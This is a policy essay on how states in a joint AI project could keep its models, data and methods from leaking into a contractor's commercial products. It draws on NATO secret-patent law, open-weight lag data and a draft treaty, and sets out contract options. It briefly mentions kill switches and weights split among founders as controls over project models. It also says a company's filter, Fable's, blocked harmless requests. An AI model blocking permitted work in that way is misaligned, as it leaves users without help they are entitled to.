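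Secrecy would also hurt the companies and might gain little time. They employ many foreign researchers, who might lose access to their own work. Rozenshtein warned that even export controls on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix a model's security problems. An American law would not bind laboratories in China, and if Kimi K2.7 could match what Fable did for the Amazon researchers, those laboratories are not very far behind. Wartime experience with secrecy orders suggests that American companies outside the program would build less on the secret work.

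The Constitution would also limit such a law. A ban on publishing research papers would be a prior restraint on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is less clear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights. A law limited to the unpublished weights of a few very capable models would therefore be much easier to defend than one covering AI research in general.

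A joint project would not need the nuclear approach for most purposes. Its contractors would have agreed to secrecy in advance, so the states could classify the weights and control the remaining know-how by contract. The nuclear approach would mainly help against companies that had never joined the project, or against a contractor that claimed to have made the same discovery on its own.

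## Would such a barrier hold in practice and across several states?

Allied governments have protected each other's secret inventions since the 1950s, so the members of a joint project would have a precedent. But the existing agreements cover only patent applications, and most of what an AI contractor could take from a project would never appear in one. The effectiveness of a barrier for AI would depend on whether anyone could detect reuse and how soon outsiders independently developed the same ability.

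### Secret patents among allies

A government that imposes secrecy on an invention usually forbids the owner to apply for patents abroad, so the owner loses foreign protection and the government's allies may never hear of the invention. NATO's *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions relating to Defence* (1962), which 14 governments signed in Paris in September 1960, requires members to keep one another's secret inventions secret, so a government can permit an application in an allied country without giving up secrecy.

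Suppose Norway has imposed secrecy on a Norwegian company's application for a torpedo guidance system, and the company also wants to apply in the United States. Either the company or the Norwegian government can ask for protection there, but the company needs proof of the Norwegian order and permission to file. Under the procedures in NATO (1967), a Norwegian defense agency certifies that the invention is secret, states its classification, and sends the papers to Norway's embassy in Washington through diplomatic channels. The embassy checks that any American patent attorney has authority to see them. The American patent office must then put the application under secrecy, with a classification at least as high as Norway's.

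The United States may lift secrecy on an invention that originated in Norway only when Norway asks. Norway must give its allies six weeks' notice before lifting its own order and must consider their objections as far as possible, but they cannot veto its decision. The originating government can therefore carelessly release an invention that its allies would have kept secret, or keep one off their markets for decades out of excessive caution.

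The agreement lets the receiving government demand that the owner waive any claim for damage caused solely by the invention's secrecy. The 1967 procedures list seven countries that normally demanded this waiver: Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Norwegian company would have to seek compensation at home, even if all its lost customers were American. The waiver does not cover government use, so the company could still ask for payment if the US Navy built the system.

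The Federation of American Scientists lists separate US agreements on secret patents with 15 other countries, from Italy in 1952 to South Korea in 1991. Their common terms, described in federal rules on the CustomsMobile website, require each government to give matching secrecy to a corresponding application. If a government uses or discloses private technical information that it received from the other, the owner should get "prompt, just and effective compensation", as far as the applicable law allows. This term covers use and disclosure, so it would not help a company that had only lost sales.

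These arrangements work unevenly. The procedures apply only between governments with legal power to impose secrecy, and the 1967 list shows no secrecy law for Luxembourg. The United States did not begin applying the procedures until September 1969, almost nine years after it signed. Pieters writes in *Patent secrecy laws and defence inventions across NATO member states* that France sends every patent application to its defense ministry within 15 days, while Belgium and the Netherlands give applicants no guidance on which technologies are covered. Belgium has no patent attorney with a security clearance. Pieters works for a Belgian patent firm that sponsored the article and might gain clients from the confusion, but a rival could easily check these specific claims.

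The agreement is still in use. Sweden prepared to join both it and NATO, and *Sveriges tillträde till vissa Natoavtal* (2023), a Swedish Government memorandum on NATO agreements, reprints the text. In the United States, however, foreign requests seem to be rare. Figures from the Federation of American Scientists suggest that all nine orders of foreign origin in fiscal 2024 covered classified data.

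For a joint AI project, the agreement has several weaknesses. It has no inspectors or penalties, and a member can leave with a year's notice, although it remains bound by its existing obligations. The agreement also appears to cover only applications that arrive through the agreed channels. If a Dutch engineer independently invented the same torpedo guidance, the Dutch government would decide for itself whether to keep it secret. The rule on lifting secrecy is also written for inventions that one government received first, whereas the members of a joint project would own its results together.

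### British and Chinese law

British patent secrecy works much like the American system. Under the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can forbid publication of information that might prejudice national security, and a minister must review the ban within nine months of filing and then at least once a year. A British resident who wants to patent military technology abroad must get permission or apply at home at least six weeks earlier, compared with six months under American law. The minister can choose to pay an owner who suffers hardship, if the Treasury consents. American inventors have a right to claim compensation, but few have collected any.

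China requires a secrecy check before anyone applies abroad for a patent on an invention made in China, whatever its subject. An inventor who skips the check loses the right to a Chinese patent. China can also grant a patent in secret, while Britain and the United States withhold the patent until secrecy ends. A separate Chinese office handles defense inventions. China is outside the NATO agreement, so a joint project with Chinese members would need new terms even for patents.

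China, like the United States, is turning to export controls for AI. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that China proposed rules in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Like the American controls, the proposed rules would not stop a company from selling at home.

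### What would leak from a joint project?

In the earlier example, a company trains a model for a joint project to repair power-station software and also sells a coding assistant. Even if the project's members kept the model's weights on government computers and checked every file that left, the assistant might still improve because of the project.

The company will want its best engineers on both teams. An engineer who returns to work on the coding assistant after a year on the project can help her colleagues without telling them anything specific, just by showing more enthusiasm for one plan than another. Even knowing that a goal is reachable helps, because a manager who is sure of success will pay for a much longer search. Engineers also bring commercial methods into the project, and after a few years nobody may remember which team had an idea first.

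An engineer can also rebuild a method from memory. The important part of an AI training method may fit in a few sentences, whereas the drawings and process data for a military sonar would fill many folders. Using a remembered method takes data, staff and computing that a thief might lack but a leading AI company already has, so such methods are more useful to the contractor than to almost anyone else.

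The project model's answers are a third route into the product. The company could train the assistant on them (distillation) or use the project model to judge the assistant's work. Members can control this route better than the others because they can own the system that delivers the answers and record each one. They would also have to watch their own officials, because an energy ministry with a good reason to use the model could pass the answers to a national software company that had never signed a contract with the project.

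### Could an inspector tell reuse from rediscovery?

Suppose the coding assistant becomes much better at repairing software three months after the project model does, and the company claims it discovered the improvement independently. An inspector could start by comparing the two models' weights and would easily recognize an exact copy. But a partial resemblance would prove little, because both models might descend from the company's older commercial model.

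The members could also plant harmless but distinctive examples in the project's training data. If the assistant later reproduced one, that would suggest the company had copied from the project. This might catch copied data and perhaps copied answers, but it would not catch a method that an engineer remembered and applied to new data.

The inspector would need records to trace a method. The company could deposit a sealed description of its existing methods before the project began, and the commercial team could keep dated logs of its experiments. Real research usually leaves failed attempts and bills for the computing they used, so a method that worked on the first try would look suspicious. But researchers sometimes get lucky, and a dishonest company could stage a few failures. The logs would also reveal the company's most valuable commercial secrets to an inspector who might come from a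 country with a competing firm.

The inspector must also judge how likely an honest discovery was. Suppose 100 companies reused a project's method and 100 did not, and 90 of the first group show a sudden improvement within three months. If outsiders seldom make the same discovery that quickly, perhaps only five of the honest companies improve too. Then 90 of the 95 improved products, or 95%, contain reused work, which would justify a penalty. But if the field moves so fast that 50 of the honest companies improve, only 90 of the 140 improved products, or 64%, contain reused work. Penalizing every company that improved would then wrongly punish about one in three.

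These numbers are invented, but they show why a secret such as the British discovery of public-key cryptography, which outsiders took years to match, would be easier to police than most AI methods.

### How quickly do outsiders catch up?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly a leading ability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had trailed by about two to six months at release.

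Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry reports a gap of six to seven months for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models to do well on public tests, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

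A joint project could keep its advantage for longer than these figures suggest. They measure how far open-weight models trail models already on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a project were a year ahead of the public leaders, an open-weight developer three to seven months behind those leaders might need 15 to 19 months to match it. Rivals also could not distill a model that only project staff could access. And an ability that depended on the states' secret reports of software flaws might not emerge from general progress.

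Even when only a few companies' AI models can match an ability, that ability soon becomes cheap to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for a few hundredths of a cent a question. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023.

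At that rate, a task that cost $1 million in the project's first year would cost about $77,000 in the second and $6,000 in the third. These are the costs of using a model, and developing a new one may remain very expensive. But once any outsider has the ability, a small software firm could soon afford to offer it, and the contractor would lose sales to many more competitors than the few companies able to train the largest models.

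### What proposals say about commercial rights

Some proposals for a joint project cover commercial rights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty, has the most detailed terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models and other intellectual property. It would need two-thirds of the votes to transfer those rights to a private company with permission to commercialize them, or to release a model's weights.

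Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, and countries or companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could block any transfer of rights to a contractor, because all the others together would have only 48%. With the support of every other founder, it would have 67%, barely enough to approve a transfer.

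Companies could buy shares but not vote, which creates a loophole. If companies bought the whole 23% and the members counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52% out of at most 77%, or just over two-thirds of the vote. It could then transfer the project's technology to an American company without any ally's agreement. The note's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits that condition, and the smaller members would be wise to insist on it.

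The draft would also restrict a contractor's own models. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved them and could verify that the new model could not automate much AI research. A contractor would therefore need permission to train its next large commercial model, even if it reused nothing from the project. In return, it could buy shares and receive part of the project's profits. The draft does not cover methods that the contractor's engineers remember, which they could still apply to smaller models.

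Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes its original 1964 terms. Member states paid for the system, and COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, hired contractors through competitive bidding. Members received free access to all inventions and technical data. Intelsat's founders were trying to spread the technology among themselves, so their terms threatened a contractor's exclusive rights more than its freedom to sell.

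American arms-export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. A joint AI project could face the same problem if one member's laws stopped its contractor from telling the others what it had built. Then the other members could not judge whether a product contained project work. Hadshar leaves open how such a project could share useful technology while restricting dangerous abilities.

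The members could write rules into their agreement with a contractor, such as a full ban, a delay, separate teams, limited civilian versions, or release with the members' consent.

### A full ban

Under a full ban, the contractor could never use the project's weights, data, answers or methods in its own products. This would stop open copying, because nobody could argue about whether permission had begun or a waiting period had ended. It would do much less to stop the reuse of methods that people remember, since the inspector would still have to prove where an idea came from.

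A ban would probably cost the contractor more than any other rule would. Once outsiders had the same capability, any competitor could sell it, but the contractor that developed it first would have to prove that its version had a different origin. The strongest companies have other customers and might refuse the work. Others would charge the members for the sales they expected to lose.

A member state could defect by giving project results to a domestic company that had never signed the ban. The contractor would still be keeping its promise, and the other members might notice only that a new competitor had improved. To close this gap, the states would have to accept the same restrictions as the contractor and let inspectors examine their own agencies.

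### Delayed release

With a delay, the contractor would lose its head start but could eventually sell what it had learned. The members would gain time to repair power stations or prepare other defenses before the ability spread. The contractor could plan for a known date, so it would probably accept less money for a delay than for a ban.

A fixed period is simple, but its length may be badly wrong. If the members chose two years and an open-weight model matched the ability after eight months, the contractor would lose 16 months of sales while anyone could download a substitute. The members could instead end the delay when an outside model passed an agreed test. This would be fairer to the contractor, but if rivals worked quickly, the delay might end before the power stations were ready. For a dangerous ability, the members might want to keep the ban on the contractor's version even after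 an outside model passed the test, since a polished, well-supported product can help many more attackers than a model that takes skill to run.

A state that wanted to help its own company could choose an easy test and announce too early that an outsider had passed it. It could also let the company build a product in secret during the delay and launch it on the first permitted day. The product would be legal by the time the other members saw it, and they would need access to the company's earlier work to learn that it had cheated. The members would therefore have to specify in the contract whether the delay covered development or only sales.

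### Separate staff and computers

The members could require the contractor to run the project in a separate building, with a separate network and separate engineers. This would block most copying of files. It would also help an inspector, because a commercial team that had never met the project's engineers would have a much better claim to independent discovery.

As with classified work, separate teams would be expensive, especially for a small company. They would also have to stay separate after the project ended. If engineers could rejoin the commercial team immediately, the rule would only delay the transfer of what they knew. A one-year waiting period would help, but some engineers would leave for a competitor, and others might reasonably refuse a job that kept them out of their field for that long.

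The state where the building stood would have the best chance to cheat, since it could refuse visas to foreign inspectors or let engineers advise a national company. Forethought proposes safeguards against the host state taking over the project's computers. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would make it harder for one state to take the model, but that state could still hire the people who knew how to train another one.

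### Limited civilian versions

The contractor could sell a version without the most sensitive ability, as General Instrument did with its sonar. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%.

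The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had failed 66.7% of the time, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of the remaining skill probably came from knowing how to write and repair software. Similarly, if a contractor left all the power-station data out of its coding assistant, the assistant might still do much of the project model's work, so an inspector could not treat a high score as proof that the data had been reused.

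Stronger limits would make the assistant less useful to the contractor. Reducing its general coding skill would make it safer but worse at its job, and a filter might also block harmless requests, as Fable's did. The limits would hold best if the company kept the weights and sold only access, because it could then watch for misuse and correct mistakes.

A state could defect by approving weak limits for its own company. A common test run by all the members would make this harder, but they would also have to agree on a passing score. According to Baptista, Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model had scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro met that standard. If a joint project used such a standard, each company could point to the most permissive competitor, so one member that tolerated a dangerous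 release would loosen the limit for everyone else.

### Release by the members' consent

The members could vote each time the contractor wanted to use something from the project, instead of fixing a rule in advance. They could allow a method that helped programmers find ordinary mistakes and refuse one that mainly helped attackers. Requiring their consent would also cover discoveries that nobody foresaw when the contract was written, which the other rules handle badly.

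This flexibility would create uncertainty for the contractor. It could not promise customers a feature while several governments were still discussing it, and a member with a competing company might delay the vote for commercial reasons. A deadline would help, with permission granted automatically if the members did not answer in time. The members might accept that for a minor improvement, but probably not for the weights of their most capable model.

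The voting rule would determine who could abuse the system. If every member had a veto, the most cautious or most self-interested member could block a product forever. If a single state decided, as the first government does for a secret NATO patent, it could release the work over its allies' objections. A two-thirds vote lies between these extremes, but it would need the second safeguard in Forethought's summary to keep the largest shareholder from gaining control.

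A member that lost a vote could let its company go ahead with the product anyway and claim that it was an independent discovery. It could also leave and compete openly. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but it faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. An AI project might face competition sooner, because a member that left would take its trained engineers with it, and its companies could start from the best open-weight model available.
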